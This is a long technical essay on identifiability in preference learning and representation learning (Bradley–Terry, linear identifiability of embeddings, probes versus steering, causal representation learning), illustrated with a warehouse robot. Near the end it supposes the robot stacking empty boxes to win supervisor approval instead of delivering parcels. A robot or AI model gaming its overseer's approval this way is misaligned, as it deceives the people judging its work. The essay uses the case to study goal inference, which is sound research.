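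Without assumptions about the noise, even the order is uncertain. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that someone may usually choose x over y although y has the higher utility. Suppose x seems better by 1 on 80 percent of occasions and worse by 9 on the other 20 percent. The average difference is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so this person prefers y on average but chooses x 80 percent of the time.

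Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose using response times, since people tend to decide faster when the difference between two options is larger. They prove that x must be at least as good as y if, at every moment after the question, the person is at least as likely to have already chosen x as y. The example fails this test because the rare choices of y would be fast and the common choices of x slow, so the earliest choices would all be for y. The test assumes that larger differences produce faster choices, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the noise.

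If the comparisons come from many people, how often an option is chosen may also reflect how many people prefer it rather than how strongly they do. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that fitting an unrestricted reward function with the Bradley–Terry model (Boltzmann noise applied to pairs of responses) behaves like the Borda rule. This voting rule gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. An option that most people slightly prefer can therefore beat one that a minority desperately needs.

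### Whether a ranking is enough

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that rankings are the wrong kind of data for training language models. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B is slightly better on two other prompts, by 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is far better overall. They prove that no algorithm using only such comparisons can always select the best available model, even with unlimited comparisons.

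The problem resembles the robot's choice between deliveries and approval. Each prompt has its own ranking of responses, but training has to balance better results on some prompts against worse results on others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples while training a model with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Performance improved overall, but 27 percent of the examples had a higher loss (a measure of error) than at the start.

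They also reject the idea that choice frequencies can provide the missing magnitudes. Nearly everyone prefers a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both frequencies are close to 100 percent, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Most data sets also contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, which is not enough to estimate a frequency.

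Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay for the better response, and collected such judgments for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on comparisons alone. This shows that the amounts are not just noise, although the test favours the model trained on amounts. The participants never had to pay, and treating money as a measure of utility assumes that each additional dollar is worth the same to them.

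The impossibility theorem applies to comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. If developers could rank complete models, they could choose the top one without knowing any magnitudes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also start from only a ranking, but theirs includes lotteries. A ranking is therefore enough when it covers the options an agent will face, including any gambles and combinations of goals, but not when someone has to infer the ranking of those options from separate rankings of their parts. Since nobody can rank every possible model or lottery, researchers usually need some information about magnitudes.

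Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, never changes which behaviour is optimal. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They compare this to counting money in dollars or cents, and conclude that the choice between such functions is irrelevant. In their setting, agents keep receiving rewards forever. If a robot could end its shift and then receive nothing, adding a constant to every step's reward could give it a reason to keep working.

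Cubing the rewards, however, can change which risks the robot takes. The reason it avoids a risk can also be unclear. If it prefers four certain parcels to an even chance of zero or nine, it might value each additional parcel less than the last, or it might value them all equally and dislike risk. The same utility function, √D, describes its choices in both cases. Skalse and Abate note that most work on inferring rewards from behaviour assumes agents are neutral towards risk, although people often are not.

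An ordinal scale with a known direction may be enough to name the robot's goal, since it can support the claim that the robot prefers more deliveries to fewer, all else being equal. But two robots can both prefer more deliveries to fewer and more approval to less, while one would give up a point of approval for a single extra parcel and the other only for a hundred. A manager therefore cannot learn from these two rankings whether her robot will annoy its supervisor to deliver one more parcel.

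## Linear and affine mixing of the recovered variables

An analyst who recovers the latents up to component-wise functions has a separate coordinate for deliveries. Many identifiability theorems for neural networks guarantee only a weaker result, in which each coordinate may be a weighted sum of all the latents plus a constant. This is affine indeterminacy, ẑ = Mz + c with M an unknown invertible matrix, or linear indeterminacy if c is zero. For example, an analyst who studies only deliveries D and approval A might recover ẑ = (D + A, A). She has lost no information, because D is the first coordinate minus the second, but her first coordinate mixes deliveries with approval.

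### Models that score outputs by an inner product

A language model turns a text x into a list of numbers f(x), the text's embedding. It also has a list g(y), the unembedding, for each token y (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To score a token, it multiplies the matching numbers in f(x) and g(y) and adds up the results, which gives the inner product f(x)·g(y). The probability of the token is

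p(y | x) = exp[f(x)·g(y)] / Σ exp[f(x)·g(y′)],

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show that GPT-3, BERT and ordinary image classifiers all have this form.

Suppose a network describes warehouse images with one of three words. It represents an image as (D, A), and its vectors for "busy", "pleased" and "idle" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If D = 2 and A = 1, the three scores are 2, 1 and 0. A second network represents the same image as (D + A, A) = (3, 1) and uses (1, −1) for "busy". Its scores are 3 − 1 = 2, 1 and 0, so it gives every word the same probability. In general, we can replace f with Mf if we also replace g with M⁻ᵀg, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M with its rows and columns swapped. The two changes cancel:

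(Mf)·(M⁻ᵀg) = fᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀg = f·g.

Roeder and colleagues prove that, under one condition, no other ambiguity remains in f. Suppose two networks, (f, g) and (f′, g′), always give the same probabilities. Comparing two tokens removes the denominator:

log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·[g(y₁) − g(y₀)].

The left side is the same for both networks, so the right side must be too. If embeddings have d coordinates, take d such pairs of tokens and write the differences between their unembeddings as the columns of two matrices, L and L′. This gives

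Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x).

The matrix (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ depends only on the tokens, so the same linear map relates the two embeddings of every text. If each output also has its own learned bias, the embeddings can shift by a constant, which makes the ambiguity affine.

The condition, which Roeder and colleagues call diversity, is that L and L′ are invertible. The outputs must therefore differ in d independent directions, which requires at least d + 1 outputs. The example has two coordinates, so its three words are just enough.

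### Properties that all or none of the models share

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample without diversity, in which three tokens have the unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first coordinate of the embedding adds the same amount to all three scores, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. A second model can distort that coordinate with a cosine wave and still make identical predictions, although no linear map relates the two models' embeddings.

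They prove that two models give the same next-token distribution exactly when suitable linear maps relate the parts of their representations that affect the probabilities. These parts have the same number of dimensions in both models, even if one model's representations have more coordinates overall.

They then ask which linear properties of one model every equivalent model must share. Suppose we append a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?", to a text s. A model has relational linearity for q if the embedding of the text with the question is an affine function of the embedding of the text alone:

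f(s, q) = Kf(s) + k.

If diversity holds, an equivalent model has f′ = Mf, and therefore

f′(s, q) = MKM⁻¹f′(s) + Mk.

The matrix and the constant are different, but the relation is still affine. So either all models with this next-token distribution have the property, or none do. Without diversity, the same conclusion holds if the property involves only the parts that affect the probabilities. The property also implies that we can compute the model's answer to the question from f(s) with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the coordinates. The probe predicts what the model would answer, whether or not that answer is true.

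Parallel directions are a more complicated case. Researchers often find that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues prove that the parts of these differences that affect the probabilities are parallel exactly when

log[p(easy)/p(easiest)] = β log[p(lucky)/p(luckiest)]

for every text, with the same nonzero β. This depends only on the probabilities, so equivalent models must agree on it. Nothing forces the complete vectors to be parallel, yet researchers keep seeing parallel differences in plots of complete vectors. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the models may satisfy diversity, or that training may favour some equivalent models over others. The theorem cannot tell us which explanation is right.

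### What mixing preserves

Any linear function of the true latents is still linear in the recovered ones. If w·z is such a function, substituting z = M⁻¹(ẑ − c) gives

w·z = (M⁻ᵀw)·ẑ − (M⁻ᵀw)·c.

Suppose the variables recovered by different models are related by invertible affine maps. If a flat boundary separates images of approved and disapproved work in one model, a flat boundary separates them in every other. Subspaces keep their dimension, because an invertible matrix keeps independent directions independent. If one image lies halfway between two others in one model, it also does so in every other.

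Lengths and angles do not survive. Let M double the first coordinate and leave the second unchanged. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but M turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1). The cosine of the angle between these is

(4 − 1)/(√5 × √5) = 0.6,

so the angle is now about 53 degrees. Other matrices can turn the same right angle into any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees.

The table compares affine changes with rotations and component-wise changes.

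| Property | Affine | Rotation | Component-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is a weighted sum of the coordinates, plus a constant | Preserved | Preserved | Not always |
| A flat boundary separates two groups of images | Preserved | Preserved | Not always |
| One image lies halfway between two others | Preserved | Preserved | Not always |
| Two directions are at right angles | Not always | Preserved | Not always |
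| The coordinates are independent | Not always | Not always | Preserved |
| Each coordinate tracks one latent | Not always | Not always | Preserved |

Researchers can make angles comparable by adopting a convention such as whitening, which transforms the representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Any linear map between two whitened versions of the same data is a rotation, perhaps with a reflection, so two laboratories will agree on the angles. But the angles also depend on the data, so the angle between the same two concepts can change if approval varies more in another warehouse.

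Another convention is the causal inner product, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024. It is meant to make concepts orthogonal if they can vary without interfering with each other, as *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as a matrix applied to the unembeddings, with its inverse transpose applied to the embeddings, which leaves every prediction the same. Some matrix can always make two independent directions orthogonal, so a right angle between two concepts is not evidence of anything by itself. A single matrix that worked for many more concepts than there are dimensions would be more informative.

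The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that this is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If we treat affinely related representations as the same, it makes sense to say that a linear probe can read a concept, but not that two concepts are orthogonal.

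### Reading a concept and changing it

A direction in a representation can be used as a probe w, which reads a quantity by computing w·z, or as a displacement v, which changes the latents from z to z + v. In a model with latents (D, A), the direction (1, 0) can be used as either, because its dot product with z is D and adding it to z adds one parcel.

In the equivalent model with coordinates (D + A, A), the probe that reads D and the displacement that changes D point in different directions. The analyst reads D by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so her probe is (1, −1). One more parcel raises only the first coordinate, so the displacement is (1, 0). If she adds the probe direction to the representation instead of the displacement, approval falls by one and deliveries rise by two. If she uses the displacement as a probe, she measures D + A.

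The general rules follow from ẑ = Mz + c. Moving from z to z + v changes ẑ by Mv, and the previous derivation showed that reading the same quantity requires the probe M⁻ᵀw:

v̂ = Mv, ŵ = M⁻ᵀw.

The effect of the displacement on the reading is the same in every model, because ŵ·v̂ = wᵀM⁻¹Mv = w·v. But suppose v and w are the same direction in the first model. They remain parallel in the second only if

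MᵀMw = λw

for some number λ. For this to hold for every w, MᵀM must be a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that M is orthogonal (a rotation, perhaps with a reflection) up to an overall scale. With the M that doubles the first coordinate, the direction (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1) as a probe and (2, 1) as a displacement, and these are 37 degrees apart.

In a language model, the difference between the unembeddings of "yes" and "no" is a probe, because its inner product with an embedding gives the log-probability ratio of the two answers. A researcher who adds this difference to an embedding to make "yes" more likely can therefore get different results in two models that make identical predictions.

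A probe for D also doesn't determine how to change D alone. Many displacements raise the probe's reading by one, and some of them change approval too. To find the displacement that adds a parcel and changes nothing else, the analyst needs probes for the other latents.

### Concepts as subspaces

If individual axes have no fixed meaning, researchers can try to identify only the concepts they care about. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) defines a simple concept as a vector a in the latent space. An image has the concept to degree b if its latents z satisfy a·z = b. The latents of all images with the same degree form a flat slice of the space. For a concept with several parts, such as "small dark red object", the latents must satisfy several such equations.

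Their data consist of one unfiltered collection and several collections filtered by concept, with Gaussian noise in the filtering. For deliveries and approval, an analyst could use four collections: unfiltered images, images with about two parcels, images with approval of about 8, and images with about five parcels and approval of about 3. Typically, n concepts need n + 2 collections, however many other latents there are. Rajendran and colleagues contrast this with methods that recover every latent, which would need about 1,000 data sets for 1,000 latents, even if the researcher wanted only five concepts and could find them with seven data sets.

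Under further conditions on the variety of the collections, their theorem recovers the value of each concept up to an unknown scale, sign and constant:

ã·z̃ = λ(a·z + k), with λ ≠ 0.

The analyst still cannot interpret the individual coordinates of z̃, but she has a measure of deliveries that does not mix in approval. She can name it because she knows which images she filtered for deliveries.

Rajendran and colleagues also use this framework to explain a method for making language models more truthful. The method adds the average difference between a model's representations of true and false answers. They argue that this average is parallel to the concept vector a, because differences at right angles to a cancel out. But they also note that an invertible linear change of the space leaves the concept the same. Because the average is a displacement and a is a probe, such a change generally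 won't keep them parallel, even if they were parallel in the original model. Adding the average difference may still steer a model well, but the method needs a justification that does not depend on right angles.

### Agreement between training runs

The theorems about language models assume that two models make exactly the same predictions, which separately trained models never do. According to Nelson and colleagues, Nielsen and others showed in 2025 that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee similar representations, although closeness under a different measure does.

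Nelson and colleagues' theorem determines internal representations only up to a rigid transformation, such as a rotation, and a small error. The error bound is proportional to √(2L + L²) if the later layers change local distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Whitening followed by linear ICA can then reduce the rotation to an unknown order and sign of the coordinates.

To test this, they compared pairs of models trained separately on the same data, looking for the best map from one model's representation to the other's. For two small Pythia language models, the best reordering left an average error of 21.9 percent of the representation's diameter, the best rotation (with rescaling) 15.0 percent, and the best linear map 13.1 percent. The linear error is still large given that the exact theorem predicts zero, though they call the agreement excellent. Even without matched examples to learn from,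 ICA achieved a quarter of the improvement from reordering to rotation for the language models and nearly 60 percent of it for masked autoencoders (networks that fill in missing parts of images).

ICA's axes can also be useful. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers on representations of cell images to detect whether a particular gene was disabled. For all six genes, the classifiers did better when the whitened representations were rotated by ICA than when they were rotated randomly. For EIF3H, for example, the scores were 0.749 and 0.725, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rotation doesn't remove information, but the choice of axes affects these classifiers because they use decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time.

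Training runs can agree on an axis that blends several latents, so neither result establishes what an axis means. To conclude that the recovered variables correspond to the latents that generated the data, Nelson and colleagues also assume that the latents are independent and non-Gaussian and that the mixing function roughly preserves distances.

### Recovery up to a rotation

A Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting an image's representation, rather than its pixels, from that of a related image, such as another video frame. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that if the prediction error is zero, it stays zero under any invertible linear change of the representation, provided the predictor changes to match. *LeJEPA* (2025) also requires the representation to follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The original reason was that this distribution is best for probes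 when the tasks are not known in advance.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that this requirement can reduce the ambiguity to a rotation or reflection. The proof assumes that the true latents are independent standard Gaussians and that each has the same correlation ρ between related images. LeJEPA brings the representations of related images as close together as the Gaussian requirement allows, which maximizes the correlation between them.

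For example, if ρ = 0.9 and D is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, a coordinate equal to D has a correlation of 0.9 between related images. The coordinate (D² − 1)/√2 also has mean 0 and variance 1, but its correlation is only 0.9² = 0.81. In general, any coordinate is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, and the part of degree k has correlation ρᵏ. The best coordinates are therefore purely linear, and because they must be uncorrelated with variance 1, the matrix that produces them is orthogonal.

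Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent latents, additive noise and a distribution that stays the same over time, only Gaussian latents guarantee linear recovery. Linear ICA, however, fails when the latents are Gaussian. The two results are compatible because ICA is meant to identify the individual latents, while LeJEPA recovers them only up to a rotation, which is exactly the ambiguity that ICA cannot resolve when the latents are Gaussian.

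The assumptions matter in practice. In a simulation of a robot arm with two joints, a linear map explained 95 percent of the variance when the researchers drew joint angles from the assumed Gaussian process. When the images came from an arm controlled by a trained policy, the linear map never explained more than half. Those data violated several assumptions, so the experiment does not show which violation caused the drop. But an analyst who wants to know a robot's goal will usually have this second kind of data, because she is watching the robot pursue that goal.

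*Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) adds that the Gaussian is not always the right target for latents such as viewing directions and joint angles, which lie on spheres or other curved spaces. *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover the individual latents up to order and sign, not just up to a rotation.

Recovery up to a rotation is enough for some planning. Klindt and colleagues prove that an optimal plan is the same in the recovered latents as in the true ones if rotations leave the cost function unchanged. In their experiments, they give the arm a goal image and plan a straight path to the image's representation, which doesn't require naming the coordinates. But a goal such as "deliver as many parcels as possible" corresponds to one direction in the latent space, so a planner has to find that direction first.

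### Finding a concept and naming an axis

Finding the direction for a given concept is easy if someone supplies labels. With three recovered coordinates, D is a weighted sum of them plus a constant, so there are four unknown numbers. If the labels are exact, four images with known parcel counts are enough to solve for them, unless the images happen to lie in one plane of the latent space. The analyst then has deliveries in their true units, which four labels would not give her if her coordinate were an unknown curved function of D. Further labelled images can test whether the relationship really is linear.

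She cannot name a coordinate merely because it is one of her axes. For any weighted sum of B, D and A whose weights are not all zero, some equivalent model has that sum as its first coordinate. "The first coordinate is approval" is therefore true of some equivalent models and false of others.

This can lead to mistakes about goals. Suppose a robot delivers one more parcel and approval doesn't change. A laboratory using the coordinates (D + A, A) sees only the first rise and may conclude that the robot has one goal. Another, using (D, D + A), sees both rise and may conclude that it has two. If both laboratories use labelled images to build probes for deliveries and approval, they will find that deliveries rose by one and approval stayed the same.

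## Variables recovered only in groups or only in part

Many theorems guarantee that particular latents stay out of particular coordinates. This allows an amount of mixing between that of an affine change, which may mix every latent into every coordinate, and that of a component-wise change, which mixes none. For example, an analyst might recover the battery charge B in its own coordinate while deliveries D and approval A remain mixed with each other.

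### Patterns of zeros

The Jacobian matrix of the map from true to recovered latents shows which latents each coordinate depends on. The entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative ∂ẑᵢ/∂zⱼ, the rate at which coordinate i changes when latent j changes and the other latents stay fixed. If the analyst recovers ẑ = (B³, D + A, D − A), the matrix is:

| | B | D | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ẑ₁ = B³ | 3B² | 0 | 0 |
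| ẑ₂ = D + A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ẑ₃ = D − A | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, prove that a coordinate does not depend on a latent if and only if the corresponding entry is zero for every value of the latents. The entry 3B² is zero only at B = 0, so ẑ₁ depends on the battery.

The next table shows four patterns that a theorem might guarantee. The three symbols in each cell refer to B, D and A in that order, and × marks an entry that may be nonzero.

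| Coordinate | Every latent separate | Groups {B} and {D, A} | Only B separate | Only {D, A} separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ẑ₁ | × 0 0 | × 0 0 | × 0 0 | × × × |
| ẑ₂ | 0 × 0 | 0 × × | × × × | 0 × × |
| ẑ₃ | 0 0 × | 0 × × | × × × | 0 × × |

A theorem block-identifies {D, A} if two of the coordinates together contain all the information about D and A and nothing else. These coordinates then equal h(D, A) for some invertible function h, which may mix the two latents in any way. Partial identifiability more broadly covers any pattern with some guaranteed zeros but not enough to separate every latent. Some latents may have their own coordinates while others stay mixed with specific neighbours.

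Block-identifying {D, A} does not guarantee anything about the remaining coordinate. Suppose the analyst replaces ẑ₂ and ẑ₃ in one image's representation with their values from another image, then decodes the result. If she has block-identified both {B} and {D, A}, she gets the first image's charge with the second image's deliveries and approval. If she has block-identified only {D, A}, her first coordinate might be B + D. If the first image has B = 5 and D = 2, and the second has D = 4, this coordinate stays at 7 and the decoded image has a charge of 7 − 4 = 3 instead of 5.

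### Content and style

Many image encoders are trained to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image, such as two crops of one photograph. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, work out which latents this recovers. They call the latents that stay the same within every pair "content" and those that may change "style". If the warehouse analyst has pairs of images taken while the robot sits on its charger, B is style and {D, A} is content.

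In one version of the theorem, she trains a smooth, invertible encoder to minimize the average squared difference between the two images' content coordinates. An encoder that output the true D and A would make this difference zero, so the trained encoder must also make it zero. If a content coordinate depended on the battery charge B, some changes in B would change that coordinate, and the average would be above zero. The content coordinates therefore depend only on D and A. They also keep all the information about D and A, because the encoder is invertible and its one remaining coordinate must be used for B.

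The argument cannot separate D from A. Whenever D and A are the same in both images, so is every function of the two, such as D + A or D − A. The training objective also does not depend on the style coordinate, so that coordinate may mix all three latents. The guaranteed pattern is therefore the last one in the table.

Earlier theorems about paired images usually assumed that the latents were independent and that each could change within a pair. Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop both assumptions, and so lose the zeros between D and A and the zeros in the battery's row. They still need to know the number of content variables, and every style variable must have some chance of changing, though not necessarily on its own. Another version of the theorem allows encoders that are not invertible, if training also spreads the representations out as much as possible. This helps explain why popular contrastive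 methods, which pull pairs together and push other images apart, work well.

In simulations with five content and five style variables, the learned representation explained at least 98 percent of the variance in content. It explained only 7 percent of the variance in style when the latents were independent, but 80 percent when style depended on content. The higher figure need not mean that the encoder failed, since content then predicts much of the style.

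Results on rendered images of objects fit the theorem less well. When the altered copies were small crops, the representation captured the background colour almost perfectly but predicted the object's class with a score of only 0.14, about chance for seven classes. When the researchers also distorted the colours, the score for class rose to 1.00 and the score for background colour fell to 0.02. The encoder trained on crops alone apparently kept only the easiest part of what the two copies share, whereas the theorem describes an encoder that keeps all of it.

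### Actions that affect only some latents

Lachapelle and colleagues assume that the analyst also has a record of actions, such as charging the robot or sending it a delivery order. She doesn't know which latents each action affects, so she fits a model with as few arrows from actions to latents as possible. Under further conditions on how strongly the actions influence the latents, the coordinate for one latent does not depend on another latent if some action affects the first and not the second.

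Suppose the only recorded action is charging, which affects B alone. The rule gives the battery its own coordinate but does not guarantee any zeros in the other two rows. For example, if D and A are independent standard Gaussians, a rival model can rotate them by an angle that depends on the charge, say 20 degrees at 20 percent charge and 80 degrees at 80 percent. The rotated pair has the same distribution at every charge level, so the rival model fits the data equally well, but its second and third coordinates depend on B.

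Adding delivery orders, which affect D and A but not B, produces the groups {B} and {D, A}. No zeros appear between D and A, because the same action affects both. Three actions are enough to separate all three latents, even if each action affects two of them. One can affect B and D, another B and A, and the third D and A. Then for any two latents, some action affects the first and not the second.

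A 2022 version of this theorem required the arrows to single out every latent in this way. The newer version allows any pattern of arrows, but does not guarantee a zero wherever every action that affects one latent also affects another. It still assumes that latents influence one another only from one time step to the next.

Such delayed influences can also help to separate the latents. In an example with a tree, a robot and a ball, the robot can push the ball, and all three positions can be recovered separately. If the robot also follows the ball, the two influence each other and their positions remain mixed.

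### Causes that an intervention leaves in place

In the warehouse's causal graph, B → D → A, the influences may act without delay. Theorems for such graphs often assume perfect interventions, also called hard interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes. A manager may find it easier to make a soft intervention, such as telling the supervisor to care more about deliveries, which changes the strength of an arrow without removing it. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, study what can be recovered without hard interventions. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*, also drop interventions on single variables and any assumption about the form of the equations. For B → D → A, the guarantees are:

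| Data | Row for B | Row for D | Row for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable hard interventions on each latent | × 0 0 | 0 × 0 | 0 0 × |
| Linear models in varied environments, or soft interventions on each latent (Jin and Syrgkanis) | × 0 0 | 0 × 0 | 0 × × |
| Enough different distributions (Zhang and colleagues) | × × 0 | 0 × 0 | 0 × × |

To see why the zero in the last row disappears without hard interventions, write A = wD + ν₃, where the weight w differs between environments and ν₃ is an independent disturbance. A rival analyst can use Â = A + 2D, which gives

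Â = (w + 2)D + ν₃.

If the weights in three environments are 1, 3 and 4, the weights in the rival model, which replaces A with A + 2D, are 3, 5 and 6. No other latent depends on A, so no other equation changes, and both models fit every environment. A hard intervention would distinguish the models, because it makes A independent of D, while A + 2D still depends on D. A soft intervention cannot distinguish them even if it reduces w to 0.001, because 2.001 is an equally acceptable weight in the rival model.

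The same trick fails for deliveries. With D̂ = D + 2B, the equation for approval becomes

A = wD̂ − 2wB + ν₃.

Approval now has two causes, and the weight of one is always −2 times the weight of the other. Jin and Syrgkanis exclude such models by requiring that the weights of a variable's causes have no fixed linear relationship. But if the supervisor could also see the charge lamp, the true model would have an arrow from B to A with its own varying weight, and the recovered D could then be a mixture of D and B. In general, a latent variable may stay mixed with one of its causes if that cause also directly affects everything the latent variable affects.

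Jin and Syrgkanis prove this for linear models with at least as many environments as latents, and for nonlinear models with several soft interventions on each latent. They also prove that no method can do better with these data. In simulations, their algorithm recovered the correct graph for about 80 percent of random models. In one model they examined closely, it accurately recovered the latents with no such cause, while its estimates of the others matched the predicted mixtures much better than they matched the true latents.

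Zhang and colleagues use a Markov network instead of a causal graph. It has no arrows, and links two latents if they remain dependent once all the others are known. For the chain, the network is B – D – A, which means that the joint density is a product

p(B, D, A) = φ(B, D) ψ(D, A).

If an analyst replaces B with B̂ = B + 2D, the first factor becomes φ(B̂ − 2D, D), which still involves only two variables, so the network keeps the same links. If she instead replaces D with D + 2B, the second factor involves all three variables, which generally adds a link between B and A. Choosing the model with the fewest links rules out the second replacement. The recovered coordinate for deliveries therefore depends on D alone, while the coordinates for B and A may each mix in D.

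Jin and Syrgkanis can keep the zero in the battery's row because they can use the direction of the arrows. In a linear causal graph, at least one latent has no causes and depends only on its own disturbance. In the model with B + 2D, every latent depends on at least two disturbances, so no linear causal graph fits it.

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues requires at least nine sufficiently different distributions for the chain. In general, a latent may mix with a neighbour if that neighbour is also linked to all of the latent's other neighbours. A direct arrow from B to A would link all three latents to one another and leave no guaranteed zeros. A larger graph can still have more latents with their own coordinates than a smaller one. In the paper's examples, five latents have their own coordinates in a network of six, but only two do in a network of five.

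### Recovery where the data vary enough

*On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) shows which groups of latents can be separated using a given collection of data. The data are pairs of images taken before and after a random hard intervention that the analyst does not observe. Brehmer and colleagues showed in 2022 that every latent can be recovered separately from such pairs if each latent is sometimes the only target. Li and colleagues allow interventions on any sets of latents, and recover an abstraction, a coarser causal model whose variables are groups of the original ones.

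An intervention leaves a latent unchanged if the latent is neither a target nor an effect of one. Two latents end up in the same group if every intervention either leaves both unchanged or leaves neither unchanged. A further theorem can give a latent its own coordinate even inside a group. For B → D → A, the results are:

| Interventions in the data | Groups | Latents with their own coordinate |
|---|---|---|
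| D and A together | {B}, {D, A} | B |
| D alone | {B}, {D, A} | B and D |
| A alone | {B, D}, {A} | A |
| D and A together, and sometimes A alone | {B}, {D}, {A} | All three |

The analyst can recover B in the first row without any intervention on it, because it is the only latent that stays the same. In the second row, changing deliveries also changes approval, so D and A remain in one group. But D gets its own coordinate, because the new number of deliveries does not depend on the situation before the intervention, while the new approval still reflects the supervisor's earlier mood.

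In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) obtain a similar result from labelled classes of images, assuming the concepts are independent within each class. Their analogy is a child who learns what a shell is by comparing turtles with sharks. If one class involves a concept that another does not, comparing the two classes separates that concept from all the concepts in the other class.

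Suppose the warehouse has charging images, which involve B, and delivery images, which involve D and A. Comparing them gives the groups {B} and {D, A}. To separate every concept, Zheng and colleagues require a condition they call structural diversity. Each concept must be involved in some class, and some collection of other classes must together involve every concept except that one. If D and A always appear in the same classes, any collection that leaves out D also leaves out A, so the condition fails for both.

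Images of safety inspections, which involve approval but not deliveries, would give D its own coordinate. Approval would get its own coordinate only if another class of images involved deliveries without approval. The theorem therefore provides guarantees for some concepts even when the data are too uniform to separate others.

On photographs of clothing, the method found coordinates that Zheng and colleagues named "sleeve length", "torso length" and "shoulder width" after changing one coordinate at a time and looking at the resulting images. The images look convincing, but the true latents are unknown, so this is weaker evidence than the paper's simulations. On photographs of faces, some concepts remained mixed.

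### Deliveries and approval that always change together

Now suppose that in the analyst's data, every action affects both deliveries and approval, every intervention targets both, and every class of images involves both or neither. The theorems then guarantee only that she can recover the group {D, A}. How much she can learn about the robot's goal depends on how closely the two latents move together.

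They might still vary separately to some extent, because the supervisor's mood changes from day to day. The analyst then has two coordinates for the group. She might observe that the robot always chooses the option with the higher ẑ₂, which lets her predict its choices between options like those in her data. But if her theorem allows any invertible function inside the group, as with the charging pairs, then ẑ₂ equals D in one equivalent model, A in another and D + A in a third. "The robot wants deliveries" is true in the first model and false in the second, so she can't name the preference she has identified.

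If A = D in every image, the theorems no longer guarantee recovery of even a two-dimensional group, because they assume that the latents can vary in every direction. The images show only one number, and the robot's behaviour also doesn't reveal whether it wants deliveries or approval. Given a choice between four parcels with an approval of 4 and two parcels with an approval of 2, it takes the first option whichever it wants.

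Suppose the robot later learns that it can stack empty boxes where the supervisor will see them, which gives D = 1 and A = 6. A robot that maximizes deliveries (D) will keep delivering four parcels, and so will one that maximizes D + A, because 4 + 4 is more than 1 + 6. A robot that maximizes approval (A) will stack the boxes. All three goals fit everything the robot did before, and no amount of further data in which A = D can separate them.

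### When a group name is enough

A group name is enough for a claim that stays true under every invertible change inside the group. If the groups are {B} and {D, A}, the analyst can test whether the battery is independent of the pair, or whether the robot's choices depend on anything besides its charge. She can also copy the whole group from one image to another, as in the earlier example, without knowing which part of it represents deliveries. For these purposes, "work situation" would be a reasonable name for {D, A}.

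"Performance" would be a riskier name. It doesn't show whether the robot raises deliveries or only approval, and it suggests a single quantity that can go up or down, which a pair of variables is not. Stacking empty boxes raises approval and lowers deliveries, so whether it improves "performance" depends on weights that the theorem does not provide.

The analyst may be able to find out whether the robot cares about approval without fully separating the group. If the data include interventions on deliveries alone, Li and colleagues' theorem gives D its own coordinate, although the remaining coordinate may still mix D with A. Once someone has told her which coordinate is D, she can look for options with the same charge and number of deliveries, which can differ only in approval. If the robot consistently prefers some of these options to others, it cares about approval, whether or not it also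 cares about deliveries. She still won't know whether it wants more approval or less, because the theorem does not fix the direction of the remaining coordinate.

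## Causal graphs recovered up to isomorphism or Markov equivalence

A robot that raises its supervisor's approval may want approval for its own sake or because pleased supervisors hand out more work. To tell these apart, the analyst needs both the latents and the causal graph, which shows which variables affect which others.

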